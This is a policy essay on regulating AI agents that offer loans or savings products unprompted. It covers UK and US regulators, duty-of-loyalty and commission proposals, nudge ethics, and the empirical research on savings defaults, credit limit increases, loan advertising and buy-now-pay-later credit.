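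The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, sets out what the regulator expects of banks, technology companies and social media platforms. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, summarises the FCA's boundary as the point where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by arranging borrowing. This fairly describes the regulator's main concern but puts the boundary too late for unprompted offers. According to Albu, the FCA's list of activities that may need authorisation also includes financial promotions and credit broking, and an agent can do both without moving any money.

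The FCA also warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for a licence, and that an assistant can come to need one later. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and then gains new functions. If OpenAI brought to Britain its plan to move from recommending cards to handling applications, it would have to reassess at each stage whether it needed a licence.

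The page followed two joint publications by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their work. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on October 30, explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On November 16, the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

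Meta launched Muse in Britain on the same day that the FCA published its page. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) responded that consumer law applies to Muse as it does to any other product. Businesses must treat people fairly, act in good faith and not omit key information. This protects users even if the operator has no financial licence, but the CMA's examples concern what a company tells people about its own product and whether its terms are fair. They don't clearly require an agent to find the worker the cheapest loan.

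The gap between licensed and unlicensed help affects many people. Mills estimates that about 9 million British adults ask general-purpose AI tools financial questions. Among the small group who had sought debt advice in the past year, 45% used AI to help. About 26% of adults trust these tools for financial advice, but only around two in five people correctly identified how much protection they would have. Mills recommended that the FCA review the boundary within three to six months of his July report. He also told the Financial Times that the government should examine whether the FCA's rules should cover the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA said in October it was incorporating six of his seven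 recommendations into existing work.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, prefers to keep the current framework, and its *Response to call for views* (2025) asked regulators to work out with industry how existing rules apply to agents before adding new ones. But regulated firms complained to Mills that they can't offer the personalised support that unlicensed AI platforms already provide. A duty of loyalty that applied to anyone recommending loans would address that complaint by making the platforms' obligations stricter.

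### Who would owe the duty

Mills describes five ways people may reach financial services through AI. The company in control differs each time, and so does the likely conflict.

| Who controls the agent | Likely source of conflict | Who might be liable, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Phone operating system | Control of defaults, ranking and access | Mainly the financial provider; the phone platform may share liability |
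| General AI app | Paid placement and referral deals | The provider, and the AI company for its own intermediation |
| Bank's app | Keeping customers from leaving | The bank |
| Comparison site | Ranking by what lenders pay | The site for its routing, the provider for the product |
| Agent the customer chooses | Fewest conflicts, but incomplete access to data | The customer for routing, the provider for the product |

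The last row shows a problem for supporters of a duty of loyalty. The independent agent has the best chance of being loyal, but the customer bears the risk if it picks the wrong loan. A statutory duty could shift that risk to the company that sells the agent, though people who built their own agent from free software would still have nobody to hold responsible.

A bank can't reasonably owe its customers a duty to recommend its competitors, or at least no bank has accepted one. A weaker rule could require the agent in the bank's app to say that it sells only the bank's products, much as Article 16 requires an adviser to disclose its range of products.

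### American states and the federal regulator

In the United States, states usually issue the licences for arranging loans. California requires a licence for anyone who arranges a payday loan or helps a payday lender make one. On a plain reading, that covers an operator that collects a fee when its agent fills in the worker's loan application. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a professional licence, but only in health care. An agent that called itself a loan adviser could instead violate the ordinary rules on misleading advertising.

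New York's Department of Financial Services issued a request for information in early December, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request covers companies' uses of AI, its benefits and risks, data and training, agents' actions and the controls on them, and cybersecurity. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the department wants to know who is paying when assistants recommend cards and bank accounts, which is the central question for a duty of loyalty. The answers will inform later policy. Kaitlin Asrow, who runs the department, had said in June that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads, according to Pizzolato (2026) in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*.

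In the running example, one of those protections would already bar an agent in New York from arranging the payday loan for anyone, because the state generally makes it a crime to lend at more than 25% a year. A federal credit union could still charge 28%, since federal rules set its limit.

In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned comparison sites that steering people towards products because the providers pay the site more could be an illegal "abusive" practice. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but the statute behind it remains in force. The statute prohibits a financial company from taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in the consumer's interests. State attorneys general can enforce this provision, and it may be the nearest thing American law has to a duty of loyalty for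 loan recommendations. An operator's disclaimers would again matter, because they affect whether the reliance was reasonable.

*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies have also left agentic AI out of their guidance this year, while state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach.

### Four ways to change the incentives

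A duty of loyalty is easier to keep if the agent doesn't make money by breaking it. The most direct remedy is to ban commissions, as Britain did for investment advice in 2013. The EU directive lets member states prohibit lenders from paying commission to credit intermediaries. A ban would also have to cover advertising fees, or a payday lender could buy clicks instead of paying for completed loans. It would not remove the incentive for a lender's own agent to favor that lender.

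Lawmakers could instead require equal commissions. American rules already stop a mortgage originator's pay from depending on the loan's terms, such as its interest rate. In 2021, the FCA ended arrangements that let car dealers earn more by setting a higher rate. It had estimated that these arrangements could add about £1,100 in interest to a four-year loan of £10,000.

In the worker's case, an equal commission would have to be very small, because the credit union earns only about $2 on the loan. If every lender paid $1 per loan, the operator would have no reason to favor the payday lender. But equal commissions would still give it a reason to favor borrowing, because it would earn $1 if the worker borrowed and nothing if the electricity company moved the bill.

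An agent that the user pays for avoids both problems, but it can cost more than it saves. Muse's cheaper paid plan costs $240 a year. A worker who takes out three payday loans a year would save about $75 by switching to the credit union, and another $117 by moving the $3,000. The total is about $48 less than the subscription, so the plan would be worth buying only if the agent was useful for other things. Mills found that just 11% of AI users pay for it outside work.

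The remaining option is to make operators liable for unsuitable offers. A payday loan renewed five times over twelve weeks would cost the borrower $162, about $150 more than the credit union would have charged. Suppose an operator that recommended the payday loan had to refund that difference, but earned $10 for each borrower it referred. If 17 of every 100 borrowers got stuck and a quarter of those complained, refunds would average about $6 per borrower referred, and the operator would still profit from bad referrals. If refunds were automatic, they would average about $25, and the operator would lose money. The effect of liability therefore depends heavily on whether borrowers have to claim refunds, and people who don't know what protection they have will rarely claim them.

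### Vague, costly and hard on free services

Critics object that "best interest" is too vague to enforce. If the worker needs the car tonight and the credit union takes two days, the $27 loan might be better than the $2 one. Another worker might prefer a payday lender because it asks fewer questions. The American rule for stockbrokers doesn't define the term.

Supporters reply that a regulator can judge how the agent reached its recommendation. It can ask whether the agent considered the alternatives it knew about and whether any payment changed their order. The better choice is clear when both loans would arrive on time and one costs thirteen times as much as the other. Close cases would remain, but an agent could handle most of them by showing both loans and letting the worker choose.

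A stronger objection is that the duty would be hard to enforce. Checking suitability means reconstructing what the agent knew about one person's finances on one day, which takes far more work than searching a log for a request. An agent's records make this easier than checking a human adviser, who may have taken no notes, but somebody still has to judge each case or a sample of them. Operators might also respond by barring their agents from discussing money at all. The worker would then hear nothing about the credit union, much as under a strict ban. A statute could reduce that risk by treating an operator as compliant if it takes no money from lenders and lists every loan it knows of by total cost.

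Critics also expect that a duty of loyalty would end free services or leave poorer users with worse ones. They point to Britain, where commissions for investment advice have been illegal since 2013 and only 9% of people take regulated advice each year. That share has risen from about 6% in 2017, according to FCA surveys, though neither survey shows what happened when the ban began. The comparison is also limited because human advice is expensive, taking hours of a professional's time, while an agent's answer costs far less to produce.

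An operator under this duty could still sell ads for holidays and televisions, and would give up only the money that lenders pay to influence loan recommendations. The amount of revenue it would lose is unknown because no large operator publishes the figure. Mills suggests another source of free help, a public-interest AI service for financial guidance, which would have no incentive to please lenders.

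A legal duty falls on the operator, so it would apply whether or not developers can train a model to put users first. But an operator can only meet the duty if its model does put users first, and the operator would have to test for this before release.

### A loyal agent and the worker

On the 1st, a loyal agent would give the same warning that a ban allows, with the suggestion to move the electricity bill. If the worker had already used the payday lender three times this year, the agent would also mention the credit union's loan, which a ban would forbid. Failing to mention it could breach the duty of loyalty, unless the worker had told the agent not to mention loans.

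If the car were in the garage on the 14th and the credit union couldn't pay out in time, the same agent might recommend the payday loan to save the worker from losing a week's wages. It would have to state the $27 fee and the $162 in total fees if the worker renewed five times, and disclose any payment from the lender. Its duty would continue after the money arrived. Before the 28th, it should check whether the worker can spare the $207 and, if not, help them move the debt to the credit union instead of paying $27 to renew. In Britain, the operator might need a debt-counselling licence to give that help.

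Once the worker has $3,000 saved, an independent agent would mention the 4% account. It could accept a disclosed fee from the bank offering that account if it would have made the same recommendation without the fee. The agent of the bank that pays 0.1% would probably still not mention the 4% account.

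## The case for steering people towards saving and away from costly debt

A loyal agent recommends whichever product serves the worker best, whether a loan or a savings account, but supporters of steering would treat the two differently. They want an agent to speak up unasked when this helps people do what they say they want, which for many is to save more and pay less for debt. A worker who has told the agent "I want a cushion" would hear about the 4% account without having switched on savings offers. The agent could also suggest moving the electricity bill, or mention the credit union to someone about to take another payday loan. It would not propose new borrowing unless the worker asked.

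### Somebody has to put something first

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue for steering people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open. They argue that some paternalism "cannot be avoided" because defaults and framing inevitably influence people, whose preferences are often ill-formed. In their example, a cafeteria director notices that customers buy more of whatever comes early in the line, so any order of dishes will affect what people eat. Their 2008 book *Nudge* lists other things the director could do, such as arranging the food at random or favoring the suppliers who pay the largest bribes.

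An agent faces the same problem as the director when a worker asks how to cover $180. It has to list one option first, and a payday lender would pay to be that option.

The argument is weaker for unprompted messages, because an agent can say nothing, whereas a cafeteria has to display food in some order. Supporters reply that silence also has predictable effects, since it leaves the $3,000 earning 0.1%. But a lender could say the same about silence on loans, so that reply is not a reason for an agent to favor savings. In lectures at Yale in 2012, Sunstein accepted that paternalism is sometimes optional. He found the objections to optional paternalism plausible but "unhelpfully abstract", because they depend on facts that may not hold in a particular case.

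### Influence that bypasses deliberation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave one of the best-known objections to nudging in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They understand autonomy to include control over one's own evaluations and choices. Rational persuasion leaves people that control, but a nudge that works through inertia or framing takes some of it away, because the choice then partly reflects the tactics of whoever arranged the options. They also reject the argument that nudging is acceptable because options have to be arranged somehow. In their view, a planned order of dishes imposes somebody's will on customers, while an accidental order does not, even though it may influence them just as strongly.

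By this standard, "your account pays 0.1% and this one pays 4%" is acceptable because it gives the worker a reason. A pre-filled transfer to savings that works because few people bother to delete it is more doubtful. Similarly, "Borrow $180, repay $207 on the 28th" gives the worker something to reason about, while a pre-filled loan application does not. Hausman and Welch's objection therefore depends on how a prompt works, and applies equally to savings and loans.

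Luc Bovens observed in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009) that nudges typically work best when people don't notice them. He argued that a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge as it happens, even if a general policy of nudging has been announced. Some savings apps round up every purchase and save the difference, which works partly because people don't miss the pennies, but a user who checks the statement can see it. An agent's timing is much harder to spot. The worker sees a message on Thursday evening, but doesn't see that the agent picked Thursday because the worker had agreed to things on past Thursdays. That would fail Bovens's test whether the message was about a loan or a savings account. Bovens also worried that people who are nudged into good choices may never learn to make them on their own.

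In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making, usually by exploiting a vulnerability. Digital services are well placed to do this because they collect data that reveals people's weak points, they can adjust what each person sees, and people stop noticing them with use. On this account, a hidden push towards saving is still manipulation even if the result is good.

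In practice, their test is harder for loan offers to pass than for savings prompts. Loan offers sell best when someone is short of money and therefore vulnerable, while savings prompts work best just after payday, when nothing is urgent. Savings prompts can still exploit people, such as when someone who has just written about feeling like a failure is told that "people your age have saved twice as much".

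### Transparency, exit and the person's own judgement

Sunstein has replied to critics like these in several books and articles, arguing first that nudges should be open and that most can be. Some evidence suggests that nudges still work when they are disclosed. In a 2015 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people filled in hypothetical instructions for their medical care at the end of life. The form's default answers still influenced them after the researchers had disclosed what the defaults were for. This helps answer Bovens, but it is less comforting for anyone worried about loans, because a nudge to borrow would also still work when disclosed. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, most people still chose sponsored books after a warning and labels.

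His second reply is that people can easily say no. This is true of both prompts if saying no means dismissing the message. The prompts differ if it means undoing the result, because the worker can usually move savings back but can get out of a loan only by repaying it. That difference disappears if the worker can't withdraw the savings, as with a pension or a fixed-term account.

The third reply is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase from *Nudge*. In later work, Sunstein distinguished people who already have a clear preference, people who want help with self-control, and people who would be content with either outcome or whose preference the nudge creates. The standard doesn't settle whether a nudge is right for the last group. A worker who says "stop me using payday loans" has asked for help with self-control. A worker who had never thought about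 a loan but accepts one and later says it was fine may belong in the last group, so their approval is weak evidence that the agent was right to offer it.

Supporters of steering can't use openness to justify favoring savings, because a loan offer can be open too. They have to rely on the other two replies, which depend on whether savings prompts leave people better off and how often people regret them.

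### What savings defaults achieved

Save More Tomorrow, a plan designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, comes close to meeting all the objections. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, so their take-home pay never falls, and they can leave at any time. Thaler and Benartzi reported in 2004 on the first company to try it. Of the 207 employees who had turned down an adviser's suggestion to save more immediately, 162 joined the plan. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months and four pay rises. Employees chose whether to join, so there was no randomly selected comparison group, and some would have saved more anyway. But colleagues who had accepted the adviser's original suggestion levelled off at about 9%.

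Automatic enrolment takes less effort, because the employer signs people up for a pension unless they object. It increases participation sharply at first, but workers who are not automatically enrolled partly catch up. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the American economics research organisation NBER, presents data showing that about 55% of workers hired before automatic enrolment was introduced had joined by their second month, and about 80% by month 20.

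The long-run effects on saving turned out to be much smaller than early studies implied. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine American workplace pension plans and accounted for losses that earlier work had tended to miss. Employees often change jobs before they are entitled to all of their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. When plans raised contributions by default, only 40% of employees went along with the first increase. Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income in the long run, and automatic increases by another 0.3%.

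The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* shows how much the estimated gain in saving depends on assumptions about employees' behaviour. At firms that introduced automatic enrolment and default contribution increases together, the apparent gain fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers allowed for what employees actually did. By then, Congress had required most new workplace plans to include both features, as NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* notes.

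For someone earning $40,000, 0.6% of income is $240 a year, about twice what the saver in the running example gains by moving the $3,000, and it is worth having. An agent that stayed with a worker through several jobs might do better, because it could warn them before they cashed in a pension, but none of these studies tested that.

### Saving more while owing more

A gain in savings is worth less if people borrow to fund it. *Borrowing to Save?* (2022) looked for such borrowing after the US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian employees in a pension. After four years, employees hired under the new system had contributed an extra 4.1% of a year's salary. The study found little evidence of financial distress, except possibly for mortgages in foreclosure.

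The results from Britain were less encouraging. The government had staggered the start of automatic enrolment for about 160,000 small employers in an effectively random order, which let researchers compare similar workers. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024), Beshears and colleagues estimate that each extra month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. Borrowing therefore offset about a fifth of the saving. Employees of small firms probably resemble the worker in the running example more closely than army staff do, so the British result is more relevant here.

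Messages may be safer than defaults, because people have to decide for themselves to act on them. *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2023) analysed an experiment in which 3.1 million bank customers in Mexico received texts encouraging them to save. The most responsive customers cut their spending and saved 5.1% more, and their credit card debt did not change. An earlier version, *Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2022), pointed out a problem with this result, which is that some of these customers already had card debt and did not use their new savings to pay it off.

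The same mistake would cost much more with a payday loan. In two weeks, $180 in the 4% account earns about 28 cents, while renewing a $180 payday loan costs $27. An agent that urged the worker to save before repaying would give bad advice, even if the worker had asked for help with saving.

Steering people out of debt directly has proved difficult too. For *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024) worked with FCA staff to test a change to how British cardholders set up automatic payments. The new screen made the option to pay only the minimum less obvious. The share who chose that option fell from 36.9% to 9.6%, which an operator could have reported as a success, but after seven payment cycles the cardholders' debt was no lower. Many had chosen an amount only slightly above the minimum, while others set up no automatic payment and missed more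 payments.

Limits on selling can work better, though people may borrow elsewhere. A 2009 law restricted the marketing of credit cards to American students. *When Nudges Spill Over* (Brown, Grodzicki and Medina, 2023) found that students then used cards less but had student loan balances 8.4% higher, and 15% higher among less affluent students. The paper still concludes that students gained, because the loans cost less than the cards. Judging an agent by whether total debt falls would miss this kind of benefit.

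### Reminders that moved the fees

*Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) reports an experiment on something close to an agent, a Brazilian platform that helps people manage their finances. Randomly chosen users received reminders that a credit card payment was due. Their credit card late fees fell by 14%, but their overdraft fees on current accounts rose by 9%. Presumably some users paid the card on time with money they needed for something else.

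Users who had overdrawn before paid most of the extra overdraft fees. Their total fees rose by 5%, while everyone else's fell by 15%. The reminders therefore lowered fees overall unless past overdraft users had been paying more than three-quarters of all fees. An operator that looked only at the average could recommend reminders for everyone and raise costs for the customers with the least money.

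An agent is better placed to prevent this because it can see both accounts. Before it reminds the worker about a card payment, it could check whether paying would leave enough for rent and, if not, suggest asking the card company for a later date. It should make the same check before it proposes an automatic transfer to savings. OpenAI's sample advice to move $500 a month would suit someone with $500 to spare, but in a bad month the transfer could cause the kind of shortfall that leads to a loan.

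### Targeted support in Britain

Since April 2026, Britain has had a regime that lets firms steer customers without being asked. FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025) set out the rules for "targeted support", which works in five steps:

1. The firm defines a group of customers who share a need, such as people with large cash balances who have never invested. It also lists characteristics that would rule someone out.
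2. It chooses one ready-made suggestion that is suitable for people in that group. The suggestion can include several products, or advise doing nothing.
3. It checks that a particular customer belongs in the group, using data it already holds or answers to its questions. It may make the first approach if it has reasonable grounds to think the customer has the need.
4. It labels the suggestion "Targeted Support", explains which characteristics it relied on, and says if it considered only its own products.
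5. It lets the customer opt out at any time.

The firm needs specific permission from the regulator and generally may not take commission from third parties. The FCA estimates that firms could offer this support to at least 18 million people within a decade.

In one of the rulebook's examples, which closely resembles the idle balance, a firm notices that customers hold an investment when an equivalent with lower fees is available, and suggests that they switch. But the rules apply only to structured deposits, whose returns depend on something like a share index, and to most retail investments and pensions. Loans and ordinary savings accounts are not on the list, although the rules do not expressly exclude credit. A British bank can therefore use the regime to suggest that a customer invest idle cash, but not to sell a payday loan. The regime does not cover recommending a 4% savings account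 either, but the bank has little need for it to, since such recommendations are not regulated advice.

Debt still affects what a firm may suggest, because a firm must not make a suggestion that it knows, or ought to know, may be unsuitable for the customer. When consultation respondents raised debt and low financial resilience, the FCA replied that it expected firms to treat these as possible reasons to exclude customers. Firms can also add general guidance on matters beyond investments. A bank that sees a customer making repeated payments to a payday lender should therefore not suggest an investment fund, but could explain why repaying the loan comes first.

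The regime suits AI agents less well than it first appears, because firms are not allowed to define groups in so much detail that the result looks like a full assessment of someone's circumstances. An agent that has read two years of transactions would have to ignore most of that information when choosing a suggestion, but still act on clear signs that the suggestion was unsuitable. Eight respondents pointed out this tension. The FCA said it was comfortable that the rules could cope with new technology.

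Firms have been slow to apply to offer targeted support. Thirteen had applied by July, up from seven in March, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026). Plum, a money app that gained its permission in October, will be among the first to deliver the support through AI, according to Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026). The FCA's rules on limited scope advice may fit agents better. From June 2, 2027, they will let firms advise on one specific need without assessing a client's whole finances, Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026) reports, though these rules also concern pensions and investments.

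Firms with permission to approach customers must still follow marketing law, and most respondents who commented on that law called it a barrier. In its *Targeted Support Consultation Response* (2025), the UK government promised to let workplace pension providers contact members who have not opted out of marketing. The FCA began accepting applications in March 2026 and plans to review the regime within two years of that date, so nobody yet knows whether customers are better off.

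### The shortfall and the idle $3,000

Suppose the worker has told the agent, "I want to stop using payday loans and build up some savings." On the 1st, the agent would give the same warning about the shortfall as it would under a ban, and would not mention saving yet. If the worker opened the payday lender's website anyway, the agent could point out the credit union's loan.

Once any loan is repaid, the agent could use the idea behind Save More Tomorrow and ask whether the worker would like to start saving $20 from each pay packet after their next pay rise. After nine paydays, the worker would have $180 and could cover a similar gap without borrowing. The agent should ask openly and pause the transfers in any fortnight when they would leave too little for bills.

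A worker who has never stated an aim is a harder case. An agent can safely assume that people would rather earn 4% than 0.1% on otherwise identical accounts, but not that nobody wants to borrow. The steering rule, like a ban, would therefore fail a worker who needs an emergency loan and doesn't ask for one.

The rule is clear about the $3,000. The agent should mention the 4% account and point out that the worker can now cover the next $180 gap from savings.

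### When a savings prompt is also a sale

The bank behind the 4% account may pay the agent's operator for each new customer, which would make the prompt a sale as well as good advice. The prompt then passes the commission test only if the agent would have sent it without the payment. It probably would have if no other account paid more interest. But if a rival account paid 4.3% and its bank paid no commission, the worker would lose $9 a year by following the advice. That is much less than a bad loan costs, but a million similar savers would together lose $9 million a year.

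Access to the money can matter more than the rate. Suppose a bank's agent recommends locking the $3,000 away for a year at 4.5%. The worker would earn $15 more than in the 4% account, but would lose more than that if they couldn't withdraw the savings and had to take out one payday loan at a cost of $27. The bank benefits because it can count on keeping the deposit. A prompt should therefore state when the worker can withdraw the money, along with the rate and any payment to the operator.

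Targeted support deals with only part of this conflict. It restricts commission, except for referrals to annuity brokers, but lets firms recommend their own products and fund the service from other parts of their business. Nearly a fifth of respondents warned that this would help large firms promote their own products. The FCA accepted that these firms might benefit, but wanted the service to be free for customers. It also dropped a proposal to make firms explain how they are paid for the service. The bank holding the $3,000 at 0.1% could probably comply if it suggested one of its own investment funds and said it had considered only its own products, even if it never mentioned that another bank pays 4%.

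## Whether unprompted offers make people borrow more

Supporters of a ban or of steering believe that unrequested loan offers lead people to borrow when they otherwise wouldn't. Supporters of disclosure see an offer mainly as information. If offers merely inform, more people should accept when the loan is cheap or when they need money, say for a car repair, and a change of wording should make little difference. If offers create demand, borrowing should also rise with more persuasive wording, better timing, or simply because credit is available.

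An offer can increase borrowing by informing people, so an increase doesn't settle the dispute by itself. For example, a worker who had planned to go without the $180 might take the credit union's loan after learning that it costs only $2. Researchers therefore have to look at who borrows and why, as well as how much they borrow.

### Credit limits raised without a request

Much of the evidence comes from credit cards, because American banks often raise limits without being asked. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) finds that about 12% of cards get an increase each year and that banks initiate 75–80% of increases. The paper uses Federal Reserve data that cover more than 70% of the US card market and, unusually, record whether the bank or the customer started each change.

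Economists measure the response with the marginal propensity to borrow, which is the share of each extra dollar of credit that becomes debt:

marginal propensity to borrow = change in debt ÷ change in credit limit.

In *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, Gross and Souleles (2001) followed several hundred thousand American card accounts for two to three years. They estimated that when a credit limit rose, debt rose by 10–14% of the increase. That is about $130 of debt for each extra $1,000 of limit, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Elastic Plastic*. People close to their limit responded most, but people well below it also borrowed more. However, card companies chose whose limits to raise, so some of these customers may have been about to borrow anyway.

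A field experiment in Turkey largely removes that doubt. In *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions*, Aydin (2022) worked with a large bank that had already approved 45,307 customers for higher credit limits. The bank let 32,624 randomly chosen customers go forward for an automatic increase and held back the other 12,683 for nine months. The average increase was $1,600, or 145% of monthly income. Customers borrowed 11 cents of each new dollar of credit in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year, which is $176 and then $448 of extra debt on the average increase.

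Customers in the comparison group could still ask for a higher limit and get one. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether it matters that a bank acts first instead of waiting for a request, which is what supporters of a ban care about. People evidently do borrow more when the bank acts first. But the customers who received the increases had agreed in writing to accept them automatically, as Aydin explains in an appendix. This general advance consent, a loose form of standing permission, did not stop them from borrowing more when the credit arrived.

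The average also hides large differences between people. *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions?* used 743 credit-score thresholds at which American banks' credit limits jump. A bank might give a $2,000 limit to someone with a score of 719 and $5,000 to someone with 720, although the two are almost equally creditworthy. The study compared people on either side of such thresholds, across 8.5 million accounts. It found that customers with the lowest scores borrowed 59 cents of each extra dollar of credit within a year, while those with scores above 740 borrowed nothing extra.

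| Study | Customers | When measured | Extra debt per $1,000 of new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Souleles | US cardholders | Within about a year | $100–140 |
| Aydin | Turkish bank customers | First quarter | $110 |
| Aydin | Turkish bank customers | By the third year | $280 |
| *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions?* | US, lowest credit scores | After 12 months | $590 |
| *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions?* | US, highest credit scores | After 12 months | $0 |
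| Bord and colleagues | US, increases started by the bank | Within about eight months | About $300 |

The last figure counts only debt that customers carry from month to month and pay interest on. Bord and colleagues warn that it isn't a causal estimate, because banks may pick customers who were going to borrow more anyway. Banks do seem to pick such customers, since the increases they started were 1.5 to 2 times as common on accounts that had recently carried debt as on accounts that hadn't. Increases that customers requested were about equally common on both. Carrying debt equal to 20–30% of the limit raised the chance of an increase about as much as a 66-point improvement in credit score did. Customers whose carried debt took up nearly all of their limit had no such advantage, presumably because they were more likely to default.

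### A letter to 53,194 former customers

A higher limit is credit already granted, which is step four on the scale. The best evidence here on the wording of offers comes from a 2003 mailing by a South African lender that made small, expensive loans to low-income workers. In *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues randomly varied the letters sent to 53,194 former customers, all of whom had borrowed from the lender within the past two years but not within the past six months. Each letter offered a pre-approved loan, which corresponds to step three.

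The interest rate varied too, which let the researchers express the effect of wording as a price. About 8.5% of recipients applied. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point, from an average of 7.9%, raised that share by about 0.3 points. Three features of the letter had effects roughly as large as a two-point cut:

- The letter showed one example loan instead of four, which added 0.7 percentage points to the share who applied.
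- It carried a photograph of a woman instead of a man, which added 0.6 points.
- It told people they could use the loan for anything they wanted, instead of also suggesting a use such as school fees or home repairs. This added another 0.6 points.

The lender's typical loan was 1,000 rand, then about $150, and most loans ran for four months. A two-point cut would have saved the borrower about 80 rand in interest. The photograph seems to have attracted about as many applicants as that cut, even though it saved borrowers no money and gave them no information about the loan.

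Some of these features could have appeared to work by luck, because the researchers tested many at once. Together, the features had a statistically significant effect on how many people obtained a loan (p = 0.04), but their effect on how many applied was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). The researchers also had little success predicting which features would matter. Neither showing the interest rate nor comparing it with a competitor's rate made a detectable difference, although the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

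Deadlines had a clearer effect. Applications rose sharply when recipients had six weeks to respond instead of two, although sellers often set short deadlines to hurry people. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that people valued the option to wait. Someone with six weeks is more likely to need the money while the offer is still open.

Everyone in the study received a letter, so the experiment can't show how many people would have borrowed without one. The researchers found no evidence that the extra applicants were switching from other lenders, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

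### Pay-later credit at the checkout

Shops with buy now, pay later (BNPL) plans offer credit to people who came to buy something else. In *Buy Now, Pay Later Credit*, Di Maggio, Williams and Katz (2022) studied the bank and card transactions of 400,000 Americans, half of whom had used BNPL. Users' total spending was about $130 higher in the week they first used BNPL than in an earlier comparison period, although their BNPL payments were only about $30.

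People may use BNPL for the first time because they already plan to spend more, so the researchers looked for a cause of BNPL use that was outside the shopper's control. They listed the shops each person had used the year before and recorded when those shops began to offer BNPL. People whose usual shops adopted it early had access sooner, for reasons that probably had little to do with their finances. The researchers estimated that using BNPL raised spending by around $60 a week, and that the increase lasted. The estimate would be too high if shops tended to introduce BNPL alongside other changes that increased sales, such as a promotion or a better website.

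The $60 is an increase in spending, not in debt. Most BNPL plans run for only six weeks, and people paid for part of the increase by saving less and letting their bank balances fall. The estimate also applies only to people who used BNPL because it became available, not to everyone who sees the button. Shops pay BNPL companies 5–8% of the price, compared with 2–3% for card payments, which suggests they expect the button to increase sales.

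### People short of credit and people who were tempted

Two explanations fit much of this evidence. In the first, people wanted to borrow more than they could and took the credit when it became available. In the second, the credit caught their attention at a moment of temptation, and they took on debt they would not have chosen on reflection. A ban on offers does some harm to the first group and protects the second.

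The simplest test would be whether a higher credit limit makes people borrow more when they already have unused credit. In Aydin's experiment, 72% of customers already had at least as much unused credit as the increase added, and they too borrowed more. Bord and colleagues likewise found that debt rose among customers who had been using less of their limit than average. Bord and colleagues consider this consistent with self-control problems, whereas Aydin considers it consistent with sensible caution.

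Borrowing by people with unused credit is consistent with both explanations. Suppose someone has a $1,000 limit, owes $400 and likes to keep $600 free for emergencies. If the limit rises to $1,500, they can borrow another $500 and still have $600 free. The old limit was holding back their borrowing even though they were never near it. Gross and Souleles made a similar point about cardholders who seem to aim for a fixed share of their limit, such as 60%. A rational planner could follow this habit, even though it looks like a crude rule of thumb.

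Credit scores are somewhat more informative. People with low scores have fewer places to borrow, and they responded far more to higher limits than people with high scores did. The Boston Fed's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2024) similarly found that low scores and past bankruptcy were the factors most strongly associated with BNPL use. Both patterns suggest a shortage of credit, but they could reflect temptation, since some people have low scores because they borrowed impulsively in the past.

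The timing of BNPL use is better evidence of real need. Di Maggio and colleagues found that BNPL payments rose in weeks when a person's pay was well below normal. Once people began using BNPL, their spending fell much less in those weeks than it had before, and the change was largest for people on the lowest pay. Someone who uses credit to cover ordinary expenses in a low-paid week is borrowing for much the same reason as the worker who is $180 short.

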